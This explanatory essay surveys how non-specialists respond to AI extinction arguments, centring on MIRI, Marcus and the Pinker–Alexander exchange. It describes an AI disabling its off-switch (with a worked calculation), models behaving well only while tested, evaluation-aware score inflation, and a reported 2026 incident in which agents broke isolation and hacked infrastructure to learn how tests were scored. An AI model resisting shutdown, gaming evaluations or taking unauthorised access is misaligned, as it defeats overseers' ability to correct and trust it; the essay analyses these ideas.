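# How non-specialists respond to arguments that advanced AI could end humanity

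## The claim, and what counts as accepting or rejecting it

Some people who work on artificial intelligence argue that AI far more capable than humans would not do what humans want, and that building it could kill everyone on Earth. Versions of this argument have circulated since about 2001, for most of that time among computer scientists, philosophers and a small online audience. Politicians, economists, journalists and actors have also responded to it since 2023, and far more since September 2026. They are not always responding to the same claim, because a few stock phrases ("AI could kill us all", "nobody can control it") cover claims of very different strength.

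*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. A request can be interpreted more or less literally. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The most literal car brakes in the middle of the highway. A more sensible one pulls over to the shoulder, and one with a good model of its passenger drives on to the next rest stop, since he probably wants a toilet. Yampolskiy calls only the rest-stop car aligned. He also describes a car that takes charge for its passenger's benefit, driving to a gym without any order because the passenger could use a workout.

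*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet. Some writers use a more demanding definition. Jakub Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, that they also have in mind a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". The difference matters for judging who would win a conflict, because a machine slightly better than the best engineer might well lose to eight billion people.

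*Existential risk from AI* is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power over the future. People in the field call a person's estimate of that chance their *p(doom)*. The definition covers any cause. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. He argues that many people find a disobedient machine implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower argument about machines that act against human wishes.

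### From the 2023 statement to autumn 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement's backers noted in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* that executives from Microsoft and Google had also signed, but none from Meta. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

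The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to help people admit to a worry they found hard to voice and to show how many others shared it, according to its preamble. That preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself, as a reporter noted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement is one short sentence with no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so it commits signatories to little, and a chief executive could sign it and keep building AI.

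The main dates around it are these:

- March 2023: Elon Musk and many people in the field sign a letter asking for a pause in AI development, two months before the extinction statement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) recalls.
- July 2023: OpenAI announces a team to work on aligning superintelligence and admits that it has no method for steering one. Ten months later, after a run of resignations, it disbands the team.
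- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It becomes a New York Times bestseller.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents hack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which the evaluator METR classes as a "misalignment incident", according to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, who has just left Anthropic, accuses his former employers of gambling with everyone's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who still works there, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent.
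- 10 September 2026: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replies that nobody needs to fear extinction by 2030.
- 29 September 2026: technology executives meet President Trump to discuss AI, amid growing concern about models that escape control, an occasion covered in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

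### Three meanings of "impossible to align"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their book argues that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title leaves out the condition about techniques, which is very important because "nobody can align a superintelligence" might mean different things. It might mean that no method could exist, even for a wiser civilisation with unlimited time; that people will not find the method with present techniques before somebody builds the machine; or that people could build an aligned machine but be unable to tell, before it matters, that they had succeeded.

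Yampolskiy argues that controlling advanced AI is impossible in principle. He objects that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before putting much effort into it, but nobody has done so for the control of AI. He then takes the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover the easier versions. But the easier versions may have a solution even if the hardest does not, and Yampolskiy himself grants that people can fully check and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He concludes that people can have "Safer AI" but never fully safe AI, and that anything less than full safety is inadequate when the species is at stake. He also poses a dilemma in which people either keep control, and some of them give contradictory or malicious orders, or lose control to the machine.

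In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy gives a proof that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. But alignment does not require predicting every decision. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, the leading chess program, but can predict with great confidence that Stockfish will win. Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts better than chance remain possible, and he remarks on the odd balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. His companion result in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also sets the standard at perfection, holding that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible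 to people.

The more formal arguments come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) numbers all possible programs and writes φₓ for the function that program x computes. P is the set of functions whose behaviour counts as safe. A universal verifier would have to decide, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out such a verifier whenever P is non-trivial, meaning that at least one computable function is in P and at least one is not.

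Applying the theorem requires assuming that at least one program with safe behaviour exists. The theorem shows that no single procedure can sort every program into safe and unsafe, but it does not rule out building a safe program or proving that a particular program is safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) build systems only from a finite stock of operations already proven to be aligned, and require every system to halt. This produces a whole family of provably aligned AIs. Gumbau Mezquita answers that such a certificate holds for one fixed system at one moment, and that no algorithm can extend it to whatever the system becomes after it rewrites itself. This objection has some force against self-improving machines but much less against others. Großmann, who himself argues that alignment is not solvable,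 describes the hardness theorems as worst-case results that do not settle the question for restricted systems.

Yudkowsky, for all his gloom, does not believe in impossibility in principle. Yampolskiy quotes him at length on the point: to call friendly AI impossible is to make a claim about every possible design of a mind, and a single counterexample would sink it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the plain confession "I can't see any way to do that", and says that he has only ever meant the confession. With two hundred years to work and no penalty for failure, he once said, he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem eventually. (The optimists have their own debt here. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* the complaint is that researchers assert solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes propped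 up by a loose analogy.)

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people cannot build a safe superintelligence with present methods in the time available. MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that ways to build AI without the present defects probably exist in principle, but calls them a long-term hope. The reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them repeatedly until the outputs look right, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. This process selects for outward behaviour without checking what drives it internally. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who liked sweet food because sweetness meant energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Nobody who knew only the rule "survive and reproduce" could have predicted this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the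 drives of a trained superintelligence to diverge from its training in the same unpredictable way.

Kraus finds the analogy with evolution shaky because AI companies have many engineers who can stop the process, run clever tests and change course, whereas evolution had none. He also thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future AI systems, too weak to be dangerous, could do useful alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too clever to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

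That reply shifts the argument from finding a method to checking whether one works. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to give someone great power. Watching them play a board game, when they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse that power. An AI that would seize control if it could has strong reason to behave well until it can. If a safe system and a treacherous one would both pass a test nearly every time, passing is only weak evidence that a system is safe. There is a little evidence of a mild form of this problem in current models. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can inflate scores.

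How bad this is depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. A participant in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that conditions in which mistakes kill everyone differ from conditions in which they do not, but denies that the difference must matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Kraus similarly argues that a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that cannot be stopped would require a sharp jump in ability, which he thinks is far from certain. This dispute is unsettled, but it is easier to make progress on than the one about impossibility in principle, because each generation of models provides some evidence about how well the previous generation's lessons held up.

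The remedy depends on which reading of the claim a person accepts. Anyone persuaded by Yampolskiy should want nobody ever to build superintelligence. MIRI wants a halt until people can align a superintelligence, which it says could take several generations of researchers. Assuring a politician that the impossibility theorems are overblown doesn't address whether current methods are good enough.

### The argument in five premises

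Laid out in steps, the case for stopping runs as follows.

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They may build it soon.
3. By default it would pursue aims that people did not intend.
4. People could not correct it or stop it.
5. The risk is therefore large enough to justify slowing or stopping the work.

Premise 1 rests mostly on the absence of any known barrier. Nothing in physics limits high intelligence to brains, and MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Even Marcus, who is sceptical of the extinction claim, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He disagrees with the people he criticises about premise 2. MIRI's staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it took two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares spend little of their book on dates, and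 their thesis does not depend on them, but premise 2 makes it urgent.

Premise 3 does not require malice, and it partly supports premise 4. Both points rest on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates the opponent. On this view, a system with the wrong goal would also resist having its goal changed, since the change would leave the old goal unmet. Premise 4 requires the machine to prevail as well as resist. As a lower bound on what the machine could do, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, which gives them about two centuries of thought each week. MIRI admits that experiments would hold such a nation back, because faster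 thinking does not speed up physical tests.

Getting from "people could not stop it" to "everyone dies" takes a further step, which even sympathetic readers have trouble with. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review*, who accepts much of the danger, complains that the book never satisfactorily explains why strange goals must end in extermination, given that humans keep monkeys around. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in that camp treat the question with sophistication. MIRI answers that people depend on air, water, sunlight and land that a machine could use for something else, that people might build a rival machine, and that heat and waste from rapid industrial growth could ruin the planet as a side effect. A reader who is not persuaded can still accept that people would permanently lose control, which already counts as existential risk, but the claim in the book's title requires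 the further step.

Unlike the first four premises, premise 5 contains a value judgment as well as a forecast, because it weighs a danger against what would be given up to avoid it. If someone gives each of premises 1 to 4 an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in. To reach that figure, the four premises would have to average more than 97 per cent, even before any allowance for the step from them to extinction. So a person can find every premise doubtful and still arrive at a risk that no regulator would accept from a nuclear reactor. Computer science cannot settle whether 6 per cent justifies a worldwide halt, because that depends on what a halt would sacrifice, what the alternatives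 are and what we owe to the unborn.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly breaks an earlier version of the argument into stages. One stage goes from superhuman systems with bad goals to a very bad future, without addressing what anyone should do about it.

### Kinds of reply

A person may reject the claim by denying a premise. Marcus does this when he says that machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be soon. This is the most useful kind of reply because evidence can support or weaken it.

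Others say that the claim is too uncertain to deserve a verdict. When Hubinger and his colleagues compared their percentages in September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where on earth the estimates came from and likened the exercise to a late-night dormitory conversation. The objection is that nobody is in a position to put numbers on the argument's premises. It doesn't reject any of those premises or call the danger small, and the article also treated the warnings as nothing to laugh off.

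A third group judges the argument by who is making it. The tech critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its own technology is going. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of debate and that interviewers defer to it. This suspicion dates back to the 2023 statement, when the Los Angeles Times asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A speaker's motives cannot make a premise false, but they are relevant to how far to trust the speaker's testimony, which is most of what a non-specialist has to go on.

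The remaining kind of response grants the danger, or at least does not dispute it, but declines to act because others would build advanced AI anyway. The *replaceability argument* is that my refusal makes no difference because someone else will do the work. The *race argument* is that we must build advanced AI before a worse actor does; Donald Trump's answer in September 2026, that the United States must not lose its lead over China, is an example. The *inevitability claim* is that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. All three dispute premise 5. MIRI replies that winning the race brings no benefit, because whoever builds a misaligned superintelligence will not control it and will die with everyone else. That reply works only on someone who already accepts premises 3 and 4, which is one reason arguments about China so often turn back into arguments about alignment.

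Few people give only one kind of response. In a single essay, Marcus denies that extinction is near, says the people who fear it know nothing about how wars work, and blames their alarm for making AI companies richer.

### Agreeing about the danger and disagreeing about what to do

A person can consistently accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5, because they think that a ban would fail, that a halt in one country would hand the technology to a less careful one, or that a milder measure would be enough. The Transformer reviewer comes close to this position. He agrees that people must at some point stop building more advanced AI until they know how to make it safe. But he balks at the book's particular demands: international monitoring of any cluster with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI, and treaties enforced by bombing as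 a last resort. He says the book spends too little time explaining why it chooses these measures over others.

People differ as much in how they act on the risk as in what they think of it. Coxon and Hubinger share roughly the same fear, but Coxon left Anthropic over it, while Hubinger stayed and wrote that the company is trying its best and has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

It is also common to reject the extinction claim and still want regulation. Marcus rejects extinction in the near term, but he told PBS that the industry's self-regulation is "not enough". *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that a week later he warned on Fox Business that AI will lead to deaths and called for more regulation. Großmann thinks alignment is ill-defined and unsolvable in general, yet he objects to MIRI's proposal to stop until someone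 has solved it, because he expects that no one ever will. He wants institutions that keep adapting to the risk. Asking these two men only whether they worry about AI would reveal very little about how they would vote.

The restraint in premise 5 can also be either *unilateral*, where one party slows or stops alone, or *mutual*, where all the main parties do so under an agreement they can verify. MIRI asks for mutual restraint, through a worldwide ban with hardware controls, and states that American oversight copied by a few allies would not be enough. Saying "we cannot stop alone" therefore does not contradict MIRI's position.

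### Who counts as a non-specialist

A *non-specialist* here is someone whose public standing does not rest on AI research, however well informed they are. Clear examples are Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. Both endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). The journalist Claire Berlinski is another. She has a doctorate in international relations and accepts that doom is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, she told the podcast host Liron Shapira that people have a lot of trouble getting the argument and that she was still looking for a version that makes "the light" go on. *Safety researchers*, such as Hubinger, work professionally on preventing harm from advanced AI. A *safety writer*, such as Shapira,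 argues the same case without doing such research.

Marcus is a borderline case. He is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and his scientific reputation comes from studying the human mind. But Fox Business introduced him as an "AI expert", and he has long been a prominent critic of the field, so much of his public standing now rests on AI, though not quite on AI research. Executives of chip companies such as Nvidia are hard to classify for a different reason. They know the hardware that AI runs on in great detail and make money from every new data centre, but neither gives them knowledge of what a trained system will pursue. They are non-specialists by the definition, though audiences seldom see them that way.

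Who counts as a non-specialist also depends on the premise. People who train models for a living are well prepared to judge premises 1 to 3. They are much less prepared to judge premise 4, which concerns laboratories, armies, power grids and how governments behave in an emergency. Marcus has a point when he complains that company researchers lack expertise in how the world works outside their technical field. A virologist or a general may know more about premise 4 than the person who built the AI. On premise 5, politicians have at least as good a claim to be heard as engineers.

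## The reply that intelligence is not power and machines would not want control

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and the mind, has argued against the extinction claim in public since 2018. He does no AI research, which makes him a non-specialist, but intelligence and motivation are his own subjects, and premises 1 and 3 depend on them. He set out his objections in the book *Enlightenment Now* and defended them in 2022 against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2023 he repeated them in emails to the writer Richard Hanania. (He also complained that the warnings chain one dubious assumption to another, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).)

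On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a debate on the subject. Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and offered written arguments instead. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and in November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

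Over those eight years Pinker has relied mainly on four arguments:

- Intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others. It isn't a single quantity, so nobody can draw a line from mice through humans and extend it to a superintelligence.
- Knowledge comes from observing the world and running experiments. Thinking faster doesn't produce it, so no machine could reason its way to omniscience.
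- Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it comes with no goal of its own. People want to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped them. Nothing like that shaped machines, so there is no reason to expect them to want control.
- Intelligence includes weighing goals against each other and understanding what people mean by a request. A machine that wrecked the world to carry out one instruction would be badly engineered, and competent engineers would not build it or give it power untested.

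The arguments about mechanisms and knowledge bear on premise 1, that people can build superintelligence, and on how much power it would have. The arguments about dominance and engineering bear on premise 3, that superintelligence would by default pursue aims nobody intended.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In the open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power which may be extrapolated from animals" to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence.

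Alexander answers by pointing to the trend in actual models, and says his case needs nothing more philosophical. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series to pass human intelligence at some point. He grants that the improvement must level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so at or just below human level.

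He also defends the stronger idea that something like a single quantity lies behind the improvement. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker himself has defended *g* in humans. Alexander cites studies that find a similar factor in rats, primates and birds, and suggests it may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI similarly merges many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

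In a simple one-factor model, AI model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. If all the scores are put on a common scale, the share of variation due to *g* is λ². A share of 80 per cent gives a λ of about 0.89, and two such benchmarks would correlate at 0.8. So if you know how well a model translates, you can make a good guess at how well it programs.

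This is strong evidence that scores move together, but weaker evidence that they have a single cause. Vocabulary, height and shoe size also rise together in children between four and twelve, because all three increase with age, not because one faculty produces them. AI companies make each generation larger and train it on more data, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once and make the scores rise together. Hanania raised a related doubt in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, where he wondered whether arguments about *g* had primed people to picture intelligence as a linear scale running across species and on to machines. The number of causes matters little for a forecast, though. If the companies keep doing what has raised all the scores so far, it is reasonable to expect by default that all the scores will keep rising.

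Alexander's most effective reply draws on a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), in which Garfinkel and colleagues argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They point out that size, like intelligence, is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, and a snake may be dozens of feet long but only inches high. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander explains that words like "big" and "smart" become vague when two things are close and each wins on some dimension, but are clear when one thing is far ahead.

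The parody shows that Pinker's conclusion can be false even if his premise is true. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can restate premise 1 without it by saying that, for almost every intellectual task, people can build a machine that does it better than the best human. Most people in the field define superintelligence this way, and the definition is compatible with the mind being a collection of separate tools.

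But AI does not yet beat people on every dimension anyone cares about, as a cruise ship does. Alexander agrees that current models are "spiky", ahead of people in many things and behind in others. He predicts that further progress will lift even their weak points above human level. How long the spiky period lasts matters for premise 4, because a machine that was brilliant at writing code but poor at judging people might fail at a step of its plan that required deceiving a suspicious military officer.

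Pinker's theory of intelligence has held up better than his expectations about AI. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that in June 2022 Pinker, Marcus and two other scholars were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put two there and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that current models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question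 about the equations of fluid flow.

A person who rejects premise 1 because chatbots make silly mistakes relies on an argument that has been wrong several times in a row. But those failed expectations were all about capability, so they are no evidence against Pinker's claims about motives.

### Knowledge that a machine cannot get by thinking

*Enlightenment Now* says that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, not by running an algorithm faster. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, an essay critical of the book, quotes the passage and disputes it. The book's claim seems right as a statement about science. Thought alone cannot reveal what an untested drug does to a human liver if the facts needed to work it out are not yet in anybody's data. Some things cannot be predicted even with excellent data. Tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly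 that no mind could forecast the weather in London on a given afternoon next year.

It is less clear whom this argument refutes. A superintelligence only has to outperform the best humans, and human scientists depend on experiments too. If two chemists have the same laboratory and budget, the better one will still choose more revealing experiments and learn more from each. MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists already allows for the need to experiment. In a passage quoted in *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*, the writer Phil Torres accused the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's book of "attacking a small village of straw men". Torres was complaining about the chapter in general, but the charge is fair when applied to its argument about omniscience.

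Some fields depend on experiments more than others. Mathematics hardly needs them. In software, an experiment takes seconds because the program either runs or fails, and a system can make thousands of attempts overnight. In biology and manufacturing, experiments take days or years, cost money and leave traces. Pinker's argument therefore gives little reassurance about computer attacks, but it is more useful against scenarios in which a machine invents a weapon and mass-produces it within days.

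The slogan that intelligence is not power also has most force here. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at Rand, an American research organisation, examined three ways AI might help cause human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. All three would require human action, and anyone who tried would still face significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The Rand team did not rule extinction out. Hanania has similarly argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, so each further gain may achieve less than the last.

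AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can be paid, ordered or deceived into helping, and may simply delegate control. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical column written in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins identifies this as one of the real disagreements between Alexander and Pinker. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity supplied by people, while Alexander expects people to hand control to AI.

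### Instrumental convergence

Pinker's best-known argument is about dominance. In his 2018 book he wrote that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into conquerors, and he gave women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. He still makes this argument, and the first topic listed in the notes for a podcast of 27 November 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, is whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

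Safety researchers agree with him that intelligence comes with no particular goal, a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. But they conclude that a very intelligent machine needn't care about people, even if it needn't want to conquer them.

To get from indifference to danger they use instrumental convergence. The reasoning runs like this:

1. A system chooses its actions by predicting how far each one will advance some goal.
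2. For almost any goal, a few intermediate conditions make success more likely. The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists four: staying powered on, protecting the goal from alteration, acquiring resources and improving one's own capabilities.
3. A capable system will notice this, as it notices other facts that bear on its goal.
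4. It will therefore favour actions that secure those conditions, unless something in its goals or its situation counts against them.
5. People use the same resources and can switch the system off, so securing those conditions can mean working against people.

An old example, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. If the machine finds that it needs an enormous amount of computation, taking over every computer it can reach becomes a good way to complete this seemingly harmless task.

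A small calculation shows why the content of a system's goal matters so little. Suppose a system will complete its task with probability *q* if it stays on, but its operators will switch it off first with probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − *p*)*q*. Now suppose it can try to disable the switch, which works with probability *s*, and the operators will shut it down for good if they catch it. If it tries, its chance of success is *sq*. Trying is the better plan whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *p*, a condition that does not depend on *q*.

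The *q* cancels out, so the result does not depend on the task. It is the same for paperclips, proofs and cancer research, and it has no term for pride or ambition. If *p* is 10 per cent, the system will leave the switch alone unless it puts its chance of getting away with tampering above 90 per cent. A strong system that reasoned this way would therefore tamper with the switch, while a weak one with the same goals would leave it alone.

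The calculation also shows how the conclusion can fail. If the system's goals include some aversion to tampering, worth *c* on the same scale, it will tamper only if *q*(*s* + *p* − 1) is greater than *c*. With *q* at 0.9, *p* at 0.1 and tampering certain to work, that expression equals 0.09, so even a mild aversion would protect the switch. Instrumental convergence is therefore a pressure that other preferences can outweigh. The thesis doesn't establish whether training will reliably produce those preferences, or whether they would hold when the system had far more to gain.

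### Whether that answers the point about dominance

The argument that an AI would seek power as a means to whatever else it is after answers the objection as Pinker usually makes it. In the emails to Hanania, he wrote that only a clueless engineer would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. The argument doesn't require anyone to give the AI that goal.

Pinker's November essay opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons because it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment". Pinker finds the story absurd, but the AI in it has no lust for domination. Other non-specialists have understood this part of the argument. The journalist Jesse Singal, for example, tells his readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly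 Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the warning has never depended on malice.

Step 1 is easier to dispute, because it assumes a system that judges every action by its results. Clark met this assumption in an online seminar on alignment, where some participants argued that reasoning from consequences is inevitable and that everyone must always optimise everything. He preferred Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. An agent that followed this principle would refuse some very effective plans, so its *c* in the calculation above would be very large. It also isn't obvious how closely today's language models fit step 1, because they start out by imitating human writing, and most humans have some things they won't do.

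Others object to the vocabulary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, considers words such as "thinking" and "understanding" misleading when applied to computer processing that is very unlike a human's. The same objection can be made to "wanting". In a conversation with Clark, ChatGPT more than once ended an answer with a teaser for what it could explain next. When he asked what its incentive was in talking with him, it replied that "want" was only a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence about them, but the teasers did keep Clark talking. The argument requires only that a machine's behaviour be directed at a result, as the teasers were, whether or not that is called wanting.

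The best public test of this reply so far is the incident of July 2026. Singal writes that OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they worked out how to communicate and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR, which published its investigation in August, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

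Several non-specialists have denied that the agents were acting for themselves. The Los Angeles Times columnist maintains that the agents were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged this behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage.

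The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines wanting control. The agents took access they hadn't been granted, apparently because it was useful for a task they had been given, as step 4 predicts. Finding out how a test is marked is still far from taking over a country. The incident shows the mechanism on a small scale, in systems trained to get high scores. It doesn't show how strong the pressure would be in a system with more to gain and better training against it.

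### The badly engineered machine

The open letter calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material. Pinker had made the objection before, arguing in a 2019 email printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that nobody would build a machine with a single goal. His 2018 book mocked the scenario for assuming that humans brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also mocked the idea that a machine able to rewire brains couldn't grasp what a simple instruction means.

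Part of this reply has aged well, and here Pinker was closer to the truth than some of the people he was criticising. A language model asked to help a factory sell more paperclips will suggest a marketing plan, and its answer plainly takes some account of what the owner wouldn't want done. Companies also train their models towards many aims at once, such as being useful, being honest and refusing to help with crimes. In an older version of the warning, an AI would follow instructions literally, like a genie. That was a reasonable worry when programmers had to spell out goals in code, but it is a poor description of systems trained on billions of human sentences.

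Understanding what someone wants doesn't require caring about it, however; a con man understands his victims very well. Two of Pinker's arguments conflict on this point. He answers the fear of a conquering robot by saying that intelligence comes with no goals, and the fear of a paperclip maximiser by saying that real intelligence includes balancing goals sensibly and grasping what people intend. If the first claim is true, a machine could grasp exactly what its makers meant and pursue something else. Pinker can resolve the conflict by saying that engineers will supply the sensible goals, but his argument then depends on whether they can.

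MIRI answers that they can't with present training methods. Robbins, speaking as Rand, grants Alexander that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, but replies that a machine wants nothing and "was built to please". This is less reassuring than intended, because a system trained to please its examiners has a reason to do good work, but also to hide bad work where hiding it is easier.

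Pinker's appeal to testing has a similar weakness. Engineers made flying very safe over decades by testing their products and studying crashes, none of which threatened humanity as a whole. The same method works for AI as long as failures are visible and survivable, but the argument for extinction is about the case where the first serious failure is neither. Someone who thinks, as Kraus does, that there will be no sudden jump in ability can reasonably expect a long run of smaller accidents to learn from.

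### What Pinker concedes and what he fears

In the open letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable large language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving this race came from the circles that had been warning about the danger.

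His admission about language models means giving up a few predictions. His admission about recklessness weakens his argument more, because his case against the paperclip maximiser assumed that people clever enough to build such a machine would be too sensible to put it in charge untested. That assumption is no longer safe if companies under competitive pressure release things they haven't properly checked, and this matters for other machines too.

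The AI dangers Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents that operate without adequate restraint. He thinks that talk of doom does nothing to reduce them, and that careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control would help. Alexander also wants better safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI development. Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned.

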